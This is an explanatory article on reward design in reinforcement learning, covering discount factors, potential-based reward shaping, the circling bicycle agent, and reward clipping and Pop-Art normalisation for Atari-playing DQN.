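# Reward design for long-horizon goals: delay, scale and the limits of a single number

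## Rewards, returns and horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number, the reward. The program acts without being shown the right move, receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of later rewards. The designer sets the goal by writing the reward function, the rule that determines the reward. This is easy enough when the goal is close and simple to measure, such as winning a short game. When the goal is thousands of steps away, or as broad as "drive well", the designer has to decide when to give rewards, how large to make them, and what they should measure.

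In a robot vacuum cleaner, the agent is the control program. At each step it reads the state, which here consists of the robot's position, its battery charge and a map of the floor it has already cleaned. It then chooses an action, such as moving forward, left or right, and receives a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and learning means changing the policy. An episode is one complete run, here from leaving the dock to returning to it or running out of battery. Tasks that have no natural end, such as keeping a building at a steady temperature, are called continuing tasks. Both kinds of task are usually modeled mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), which assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

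### Return, value and advantage

A single reward is not what the agent maximises. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, "expected" because chance affects how any run turns out. That sum is the return. Most work uses a version in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

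Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. The return is therefore just the next reward when $\gamma = 0$ and the plain sum of all future rewards when $\gamma = 1$.

One reason to discount is to keep returns finite in tasks that never end. Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite return, so their sums can't be used to rank them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the return stays finite if $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded; a steady reward of 1 adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Episodes that must end do not have this problem, and the glossary in *Reinforcement Learning from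 Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people sometimes leave discounting out, which amounts to $\gamma = 1$. Practitioners often discount episodic tasks anyway, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Discounting also favors finishing sooner. If the vacuum cleaner's only reward is 1 for docking, a 200-step run and a 2,000-step run have the same return without discounting. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the returns are about 0.82 and 0.14.

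The value function gives the return to expect from a state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. The difference between the two is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the policy's average from the same state. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is at a doorway and earns a reward of 1 for docking, with a discount factor of 0.99. Going left earns the reward after 10 steps, making it worth 0.90, while going right earns it after 30 steps, making it worth 0.74. If the policy picks each direction half the time, the doorway has a value of 0.82. Left then has an advantage of +0.08 and right has an advantage of −0.08, so a learning algorithm should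 make left more likely. Value estimates like these help with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. They let the algorithm evaluate the turn at the doorway before the vacuum cleaner docks.

### The arithmetic of delay

Because the discount compounds, small changes in $\gamma$ have large effects over long delays. The table shows the present value of a reward of 1.

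| Discount factor | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away counts for less than an immediate reward of 0.0001. A policy that takes the smaller reward and gives up the larger one would be the correct solution to the problem as the designer posed it.

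The second column gives the effective horizon, a rule of thumb for how far ahead rewards still count. A reward's weight falls gradually with delay, to about 37% at the horizon and below 1% at roughly five horizons. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in real time depends on how often the agent acts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a vacuum cleaner that makes ten decisions a second has a horizon of ten seconds. Extending that to a half-hour clean, which is 18,000 decisions, would require a discount factor of about 0.99994.

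The choice of discount factor can reverse which action is best. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give two small examples, each with a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. In the first, the right branch leads to a distant reward of 200, which is worth 5.12 at a discount factor of 0.4, 12.50 at 0.5 and 131.22 at 0.9, so the best choice switches from left to right between 0.4 and 0.5. In the second, the right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, so it is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. Left is best at 0.2, right is best at 0.5, and left is best again at 0.9. Heavy discounting makes the 50 count for little, moderate discounting makes it count for much more than the loss one step later, and light discounting makes the two nearly cancel. Lengthening the horizon a little can therefore make the choice worse, even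 when lengthening it further would make the choice better.

### Why not set the discount factor close to 1?

If the goal is far away, a discount factor of 0.9999 looks like the natural answer. It has a price in learning.

One drawback of a longer horizon is that returns are noisier, because each return adds up more partly random rewards. If each reward carries independent noise of variance 1, the variance of the return is $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 500 at $\gamma = 0.999$. If the true difference between two actions is the same in both cases, the learner needs about ten times as many trial runs to detect it at $\gamma = 0.999$.

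State values also grow as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the differences between them, which determine the best choice, do not. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, where the step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other steps give none. At a discount factor of 0.8, the values of the three states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and worst state is about 2 in both cases, but at 0.99 each value includes a constant of about 100, the average reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$, so a 2% error in an estimate can hide the gap.

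Learning is also slower when $\gamma$ is closer to 1. Many algorithms compute the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. In the standard analysis, each full round of these updates is guaranteed only to reduce the largest error to $\gamma$ times its previous value, so halving the error can take about 69 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 693 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Naik and colleagues point out that powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appear in the theoretical bounds on how much experience is needed by Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates action values.

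It is less clear how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. A good part of it, though probably not all, seems to come from estimating large numbers. When Naik and colleagues subtracted the average reward, which removes the large constant from the values, Q-learning on a queueing problem no longer did worse as the discount factor approached 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) covered a wider set of tests with neural networks and found only that the same subtraction reduced the harm from a large discount factor.

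Scarce data strengthens the case for a shorter horizon. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise in its data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. For these agents, a lower discount factor tightens the guarantee on performance but biases the solution away from the best long-run policy. The discount factor should be lower when the set of recordings is smaller or has more gaps.

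Experiments also show that the best horizon is intermediate and depends on the task. Samiei and colleagues tried ten discount factors, including 1 (no discounting), on three gridworlds, which are simulated floors divided into squares. The best horizons were 16 and 32 steps for collecting 40 scattered items, 32 to 512 for reaching a goal past lava squares, and 128 for a set of four rooms with a time-limited jackpot. No discounting was never the best choice. These are tiny problems, with results averaged over five runs, so the numbers will not carry over to a robot or a video game.

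Researchers disagree about whether the discount factor is part of the task or of the algorithm. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) follows a common convention by including it in the definition of the task. Naik and colleagues, writing about continuing tasks, treat it as a setting of the algorithm and the long-run average reward as the real aim. The second view fits most practical cases better. The designer of a robot vacuum cleaner discounts because the agent would otherwise learn too slowly or not at all, not because the owner values a clean floor 1% less for every tenth of a second that passes.

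### Sparse and shaped rewards

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step. For example, a vacuum cleaner might receive 1 when it docks with the whole floor clean, and 0 otherwise. This reward measures the outcome and leaves the method open, so the designer does not need to know the best route around the sofa and cannot bias the agent towards a bad one. But an untrained agent may never receive the reward. If success requires one exact sequence of 20 moves with three options each, an agent choosing at random will find it about once in 3.5 billion attempts, and every failed attempt earns the same zero. After a success, the algorithm still has to work out which moves mattered.

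A shaped reward adds rewards for intermediate steps, say 0.01 for each newly cleaned patch of floor. The agent then gets some reward within seconds of acting, so a shorter horizon may be enough. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains why this appeals to engineers who train driving programs. Much of a drive's value becomes known only at its end, after minutes or hours, and it is hard to assign credit over that much time.

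The drawback of shaping is that it rewards the agent for following the designer's guess about how to do the task. Knox and colleagues condense the advice of the standard textbooks into a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They recommend keeping the true reward and the shaping reward as two separate functions, because shaping can speed up early learning while lowering the best result the agent can reach, and the designer notices the speed-up rather than the lower limit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts a bonus given once, at a milestone, with a bonus given on every step. The single bonus cannot accumulate, though it can still change which course of action scores best. The repeated bonus can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form, leaves the best policies unchanged.

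### Multiplying and shifting rewards

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change which policies are best. If all rewards double, the return of every policy doubles, and their ranking stays the same. Jenner and colleagues note that this holds however the environment behaves. The size of rewards still affects how well algorithms learn in practice. But doubling only some rewards, such as the reward for clean floor but not the penalty for bumping into furniture, changes the trade-off between them, and possibly the best policy.

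Adding a constant to every step is a different matter. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to each reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state, and the ranking of policies survives. When episodes can differ in length, a longer episode collects the constant more times. Suppose, with no discounting, that finishing the job takes 10 steps and pays 5 at the end, while all other rewards are zero:

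- **Original rewards:** finishing returns 5 and quitting after one step returns 0, so finishing is best.
- **Subtract 1 from every step:** finishing returns 5 − 10 = −5 and quitting returns −1, so quitting is best.
- **Add 1 to every step:** finishing returns 5 + 10 = 15 and wandering for 100 steps until the battery dies returns 100, so wandering is best.

The sign of the reward on ordinary steps therefore determines whether ending the episode is attractive. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with a simulated pendulum that a controller has to hold upright. When each step carried a penalty and the episode stopped once the pendulum left a permitted region, the policy search had a false optimum, which was to drive the pendulum out of the region and avoid further penalties. Replacing the penalties with positive rewards removed the false optimum. Adding a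 constant to the reward can change its sign, and this constant is easy to overlook when a program infers the reward from human preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case in which adding a constant to the learned function does not change how well it fits the preference data. The data therefore do not determine the constant, and if the function is used as the reward in a task of variable length, an arbitrary number can determine whether the agent should stop or continue.

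### True objective and proxy reward

All of this assumes that the reward measures the right thing. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, and a proxy reward is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a clean home and no broken vases, whereas the machine can count the patches of floor it has crossed or the dust its sensor registers. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A designer has to quantify each of these and combine them into one number. Both sparse and shaped rewards can be proxies. A single reward at the end of an episode is still a proxy if it depends on the dust sensor. To be safe to maximise, a proxy has to rank the same policies highest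 as the true objective does, even when the comparison includes policies that the designer has never seen and the agent may yet find, but its numerical values don't have to match.

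## A bicycle that rode in circles: rewards for progress

A simulated bicycle provided an early example of a shaped reward under which the wrong policy scored highest. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep the bicycle upright and then to ride it to a specific place. A very sparse reward was enough for balancing. For riding to the goal, they added rewards for progress, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

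### Balancing, then riding to a goal

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task. At each step the agent received the bicycle's angle of lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean its weight to one side. The only reward was a penalty when the bicycle fell over.

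A fall can follow several turns of the handlebars, any of which may have caused it. To assign credit among them, the agent kept eligibility traces, a fading record of its recent choices. When a penalty came, the agent attributed most of it to the choices with the strongest traces.

In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. An agent fell about 500 times, on average over 40 agents, before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, describes the reinforcement learning approach less favourably, reporting that the system still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides.

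A penalty for falling works for balancing because a beginner falls on every ride, so every ride provides some information. A reward for reaching a distant goal provides much less, because an agent that can barely balance will almost never get there. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, a method from animal training in which the trainer first rewards rough approximations of the desired behaviour. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles, collecting reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the other half.

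Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre of approach, the goal is 100 metres away and there is no discounting. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 and ends the ride. Riding in a circle 20 metres across earns 20 per lap, so five laps earn as much as reaching the goal, and further laps add reward without limit. The direct fix is to subtract 1 for every metre lost, which makes the total for each lap zero. Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined task of balancing and riding to the goal, but the loophole is general, and a boat-racing program later circled in much the same way to collect targets.

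Even if the penalty for moving away from the goal equals the reward for moving towards it, an agent that discounts future rewards can still gain by going back and forth. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that moves one metre towards the goal and then one metre back gains 1 and loses 0.9, because the penalty comes a step later. It can repeat this for a small net gain of 0.1 each time without getting any closer to the goal.

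### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the task. With any choice of potential, the policies that are best with the added reward are exactly those that were best without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if the added reward does not have this form, there are environments in which it makes a worse policy come out best. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other form of added reward that is guaranteed to be safe.

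They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that break this rule, and showed how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. For a robot vacuum cleaner, a distance potential could measure how far the robot is from the dock, and a subgoal potential could count the rooms it has finished.

The proof that this form is safe takes one line of algebra. Take a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

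$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum. Its potential is added when the agent enters and subtracted, with the same discount, when the agent leaves, so the two terms cancel and the sum telescopes. If the path never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the full ranking of policies does not change.

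The same sum applies from any later state, so shaping changes the value of each action in state $s$ from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This doesn't change the differences between actions, or their advantages.

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the discount factor is 0.9 and the ride starts at distance 5. A step from 5 to 4 gives a reward of $0.9 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.4$, and the step back gives $0.9 \times (-5) + 4 = -0.5$. The table compares four endless rides.

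| Ride | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, then stay there | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, then 0 | 5 |
| Back and forth between distances 5 and 4 | 1.4, −0.5, 1.4, −0.5, and so on | 5 |
| Standing still at distance 5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and so on | 5 |
| Straight away from the goal | −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, and so on | 5 |

An agent that circles between 5 and 4 forever earns no more from shaping than one that rides straight to the goal. Each trip from 5 to 4 and back does earn a positive reward, $1.4 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, as circling did under the original bicycle reward. But each trip counts for only 0.81 as much as the one before, so the endless series adds up to $0.95/0.19 = 5$, which the straight ride earns within five steps. If reaching the goal also gives a reward of 1, only the straight ride collects it, and its lead after discounting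 is 0.66, exactly what it would be without shaping.

The chapter *Reward Shaping* traces an earlier form of the safe half of the 1999 paper's theorem to work by Porteus in 1975. It also notes that the converse depends on an assumption about the environment's transitions, and that a similar converse holds under weaker ones.

The converse is about additions that must be safe in every environment. In one particular environment, many other additions are harmless. If going right at a doorway is better than going left by 1, a single bonus of 0.01 for going left will not change the best choice there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. To use that larger set, the designer needs some knowledge of the task that the potential-based form does not require.

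### Where the guarantee fails

If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains. It depends on where and when the episode ended, and the agent can influence both.

Suppose the bicycle again starts at distance 5 from the goal with a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the designer uses a potential of 10 minus the distance. A short route leads in 4 steps to a ditch at distance 1, which ends the ride. A safe road reaches the goal in 14 steps. Without shaping, the ditch is worth 0 and the road 0.25. With shaping, riding into the ditch becomes the best policy, because the ditch is worth $0.656 \times 9 - 5 = 0.90$ and the road is worth $0.25 + 0.229 \times 10 - 5 = -2.46$.

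Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode can end fixes this. Both routes then lose exactly 5, so the road is again ahead by 0.25. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the rule also applies when the experimenter stops an episode at a time limit. Otherwise the agent keeps the potential it has when time runs out, and can gain by being in a high-potential state then.

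Following the rule at a time limit can make returns noisier. In the ditch example, an agent that runs out of time at distance 1 loses its potential of 9 in a single step. Unless the agent can observe the clock, it can't predict whether the same move from the same place will lead to that loss.

When the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent learns $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$ as the value of each action, which can change the order of the actions. Suppose turning left is worth 1.0 and turning right is worth 0.9, and the designer gives left a potential of 0.3 and right a potential of 0. The agent learns values of 0.7 for left and 0.9 for right, and picks the wrong direction. To choose correctly, it has to add the potential back to each learned value before comparing them.

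In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues describe a later attempt to get around this. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any added reward that depends only on the current step into a potential over states, actions and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change which policy is best.

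### Why a safe reward can still slow learning

The theorem compares policies by their exact returns, which a learner does not have at the start of training. It holds whether the potential is plus or minus the distance to the goal. With plus the distance, a step away from the goal at distance 5 adds 0.4 to the reward, and a step towards it subtracts 1.4. The best policy is still to ride straight to the goal, but the agent would spend its early training riding the other way and might never reach the goal in a practical amount of time.

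In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares two agents that learn action values. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential, while the other receives no shaping rewards but has each state's potential added to its starting estimates. Wiewiora proved that both make the same updates throughout learning, and that their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

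A potential works as a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess helps the agent learn faster, but a bad one has to be corrected through experience. In a small problem, the designer could skip shaping and enter the guess directly as starting values. With a neural network, the starting estimates for individual states are difficult to set, so shaping is the more practical way to supply the same information.

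Müller and Kudenko show how much the starting estimates matter even when the potential is perfect. They used a 25-by-25 gridworld where an agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right and received a reward only at the goal. Their potential was the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, every optimal move gives a reward of exactly zero and every other move gives less, so in principle the agent can find the best route by looking one step ahead.

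In practice the result depended on the initial action values. When they all started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, but its performance took many more steps to settle. Starting them only 0.01 away from zero removed that delay too.

If an agent's initial estimates are too high, every untried move looks better than those it has tested, so it has to test them all, possibly several times. If the estimates are too low, the first move the agent happens to try looks better than the rest, and the agent repeats it even if it is poor. In Q-learning, a move's estimate rises after its first trial only if the shaped reward is above $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the initial estimate. Shaping guides early learning well when the rewards for helpful moves are above this threshold and those for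 unhelpful moves are below it.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential of every state by a constant, except the states where an episode ends:

$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1}$$

Lowering the potential of every ordinary state by the same amount adds a constant $b$ to the reward on every ordinary step. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, all estimates start at 0, and the original shaping adds 0.3 for a good move and subtracts 0.3 for a bad one. The agent receives −0.7 or −1.3, so both moves look worse than anything it has not tried. Setting $b = 1$ changes these rewards to 0.3 and −0.3. At a discount factor of 0.9, this requires lowering the potentials by 10.

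Unlike a plain bonus of 1 on every step, the shifted potential cannot change the best policy, because an adjustment on the last step makes the shift's total discounted contribution the same however long the episode lasts. In the example, that adjustment adds 10 to the reward for any ending, so an agent in early training may learn to seek endings of any kind, including falls. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which ending the agent reaches. They tested their analysis on gridworlds and two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and report that the results supported it, including with neural networks.

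The size of the potential also has limits. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, other steps earn 0 and all estimates start at 0, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require the potentials to stay between 0 and 1. The potentials in the repaired ditch example go far above 1. The last step into the goal earns 1 but subtracts a potential of 9, so the agent's first success brings a reward of −8. The theorem still holds, and the agent would eventually learn that the goal is the best place to end up, but its first success makes the goal look like a bad one.

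### Shaping that depends on actions or changes during training

Many exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states and are not derived from a potential. The size of the bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far in training. An agent can end up pursuing such a bonus instead of the task. In one known example, an agent stays near a source of random events, such as a television showing noise, because the events never become familiar.

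In theory, several methods let an agent use such bonuses without changing the best policy. One subtracts all the bonuses of an episode on its last step, and a more general version subtracts each bonus after a set delay. Another, by Behboudian and colleagues, shrinks the bonuses steadily to zero before training ends. When Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards, none did better than an agent that simply kept its exploration bonus.

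Discounting may be one reason why taking back a bonus later works poorly in long episodes. At a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 given 1,000 steps earlier takes a penalty of about 23,000. A learner that estimates values from noisy samples will have trouble with rewards of such different sizes. The shrinking bonus has a different weakness, which is that it disappears on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent has finished exploring.

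Forbes and colleagues propose ADOPS, a method that adjusts a bonus only when it would change which action the agent prefers. The agent keeps two sets of value estimates, one for the task's own rewards and one for the bonuses. Suppose left is worth 10 in task rewards and right is worth 9. Right may lead to more bonus than left, as long as the difference stays below 1. If the difference would reach 1, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep left ahead. When an action is among the best for the task but the bonuses would rank it lower, ADOPS raises its bonus.

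ADOPS lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods rule out. Forbes and colleagues prove that some rewards of this kind preserve the best policies even though they cannot be written in potential-based form. This does not contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because ADOPS uses value estimates from the particular task to determine which bonuses are harmless in that task.

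In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS did better than the plain exploration bonus, which the earlier methods had failed to do. The evidence comes from one game, although a very hard one. The ideal version of the method needs the exact values of the best policy, but in a real run the agent has only its own estimates. These are poor early in training, so some of its corrections will be wrong at first.

A potential can also change over time without breaking the guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in 2012 for potentials that depend on the state and the time:

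$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here $t$ is when the agent entered $s$, and $t'$ is when it enters $s'$. The sum still telescopes because the agent gives back on leaving a state the same potential it received on entering. If the potential of a state was 3 on entry and the program uses a newer value of 1 on exit, the two no longer cancel and the agent keeps a surplus. Müller and Kudenko add that Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when potentials change. The best policy stays the same, but no choice of starting values reproduces how the agent learns.

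Modern training systems can easily create such mismatches. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they reuse many times. If the program computes the shaping reward for one stored step with an old potential and for the next step with a new one, the potential of the state between them does not cancel. Rescaling rewards during training can cause the same problem if the scale changes between the step that adds a state's potential and the step that subtracts it.

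*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026) examines when guarantees still hold under these conditions. It compares twelve families of methods, including exploration bonuses, human feedback and rewards produced with large pretrained models. It distinguishes shaping rewards that change because the agent has moved to another state from those that change because training has revised the shaping function. It also separates methods that add to the task's reward from those that replace it, since a guarantee about added rewards does not apply to a replacement.

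Bahrpeyma classifies the methods by how the shaping changes over time, what information drives the change and what kind of guarantee remains. The analysis leaves open how fast a shaping reward can adapt before it destabilises the learner. A potential that follows the agent's improving value estimates should give better guidance than a fixed one, but each revision also changes the rewards the agent is learning those estimates from.

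## Atari games: rewards of very different size

A reward can measure the right thing and still be too large or too small for the program that learns from it. DeepMind faced this problem with DQN (deep Q-network), a program from 2015 that learned to play dozens of Atari 2600 games. DQN combined Q-learning with a neural network that estimated the action values, and its reward at each step came from the change in the game's score. DeepMind wanted it to learn every game with the same settings, including the step size, which determines how far each update moves the network's weights. But the size of the scores varies widely between games. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that a rally in Pong is worth 1 or −1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600.

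Multiplying all of a game's rewards by 1,000 doesn't change the best policy, but it increases the values the network has to predict and therefore the size of its updates. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) measured the average training loss, the squared prediction error the network is trained to reduce, on each of 57 Atari games. The loss was below 0.01 in a few games and above 10,000 in a few others.

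### Why large rewards destabilise a network

Suppose the network predicts a value $q$ for an action and the target, computed from the rewards that follow, is $y$. The squared-error loss and its gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(q-y)^2, \qquad \nabla L = (q-y)\,\nabla q$$

If the network predicts 0, a target of 1 gives an error of −1 and a target of 100 gives an error of −100. A reward 100 times larger therefore produces a gradient 100 times larger.

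In a model with a single weight this would do no harm. The weight has to end up a hundred times larger to predict 100, so updates that are a hundred times larger get it there in the same number of steps. The trouble comes from having several layers. Take the smallest possible two-layer network, which computes $q = wh$ from a feature $h = \theta x$. With step size $\alpha$, one update changes the two weights to

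$$w - \alpha(q-y)h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta - \alpha(q-y)wx$$

Let $x = 1$, $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, and suppose the network's prediction is half its target. If the target is 1, then $w = 0.5$ and the update moves $\theta$ from 1 to 1.0025. If the target is 100, then $w = 50$ and the update moves $\theta$ from 1 to 26. The new prediction is about 1,313, thirteen times the target, and the next update will be larger.

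The change in $\theta$ was 10,000 times larger because it depends on both the error and the weight above it, and both grow with the target. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that each doubling of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers "for no clear reason". A step size 10,000 times smaller would fix the second case but almost stop learning in the first. Tuning the step size for each game doesn't fully solve the problem either, because returns grow as the agent improves.

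### Clipping

DQN's remedy was to clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1:

$$\operatorname{clip}(r) = \max(-1, \min(1, r))$$

"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" clipped both rewards and prediction errors to between -1 and 1. Most Atari games have no rewards between 0 and 1, so clipping the rewards keeps only their sign. An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score often, regardless of how much each score is worth.

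In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping reduces both a ghost worth 1,600 points and a pellet worth 25 (the figure van Hasselt and colleagues give) to a reward of 1. Two pellets then earn more reward than a ghost, although they bring in 50 points instead of 1,600, so clipping can change which policy is best. Dann and Thangarajah (2021) note in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* that a strike in Bowling earns no more reward than knocking down one pin.

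Clipping still works well across Atari games overall, because in many of them frequent scoring is a good way to get a high total. When Schaul and colleagues compared clipping with three ways of learning from raw scores, clipping gave the highest mean score. That success depends on how the games were designed. A trading program with clipped rewards could learn to accept an occasional ruinous loss in exchange for many small gains.

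Clipping rewards also does not put every game's returns on the same scale. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of about 100, while a reward of 1 every thousand steps gives a return of at most about 1.

### Pop-Art: normalising the targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues left the rewards alone and rescaled the targets. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets, and trains the network to predict

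$$\tilde{y} = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

After each new target, it updates the statistics with a small rate $\beta$:

$$\mu_t = (1-\beta)\mu_{t-1} + \beta y_t, \qquad \nu_t = (1-\beta)\nu_{t-1} + \beta y_t^2, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \nu_t - \mu_t^2$$

The agent reverses the normalisation to get a value in ordinary points, $q = \sigma(wh + b) + \mu$, where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and the constant of the network's last layer.

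This creates a new problem, because any change to $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes every prediction at once. Suppose $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and the last layer outputs 2 for some state, so the predicted value is 2. A large reward elsewhere in the game then moves the statistics to $\mu = 5$ and $\sigma = 10$. The same output now means $10 \times 2 + 5 = 25$, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. Pop-Art prevents the jump by rescaling the last layer whenever the statistics change:

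$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

In the example, the output becomes −0.3 and the predicted value is $10 \times (-0.3) + 5 = 2$, as before.

Pop-Art updates the statistics before it updates the network, which limits the effect of a sudden large target. The normalised target cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in size, or about 100 when $\beta = 0.0001$. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to compute the value of binary numbers up to 1,023, with 65,535 as the target once in every 1,000 examples. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size because of the rare large target, so it learned very little in between. Normalising without rescaling the last layer allowed a step size ten times larger, but each large target spoiled the predictions for the small ones. Pop-Art used the same larger step size and avoided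 that damage.

They then trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games in three ways and recorded the typical size of the gradient in each game. The table shows how widely this size varied across the middle 95% of games.

| Training | Spread of gradient sizes between games |
|---|---|
| Raw rewards | More than six orders of magnitude |
| Clipped rewards | Almost four orders of magnitude |
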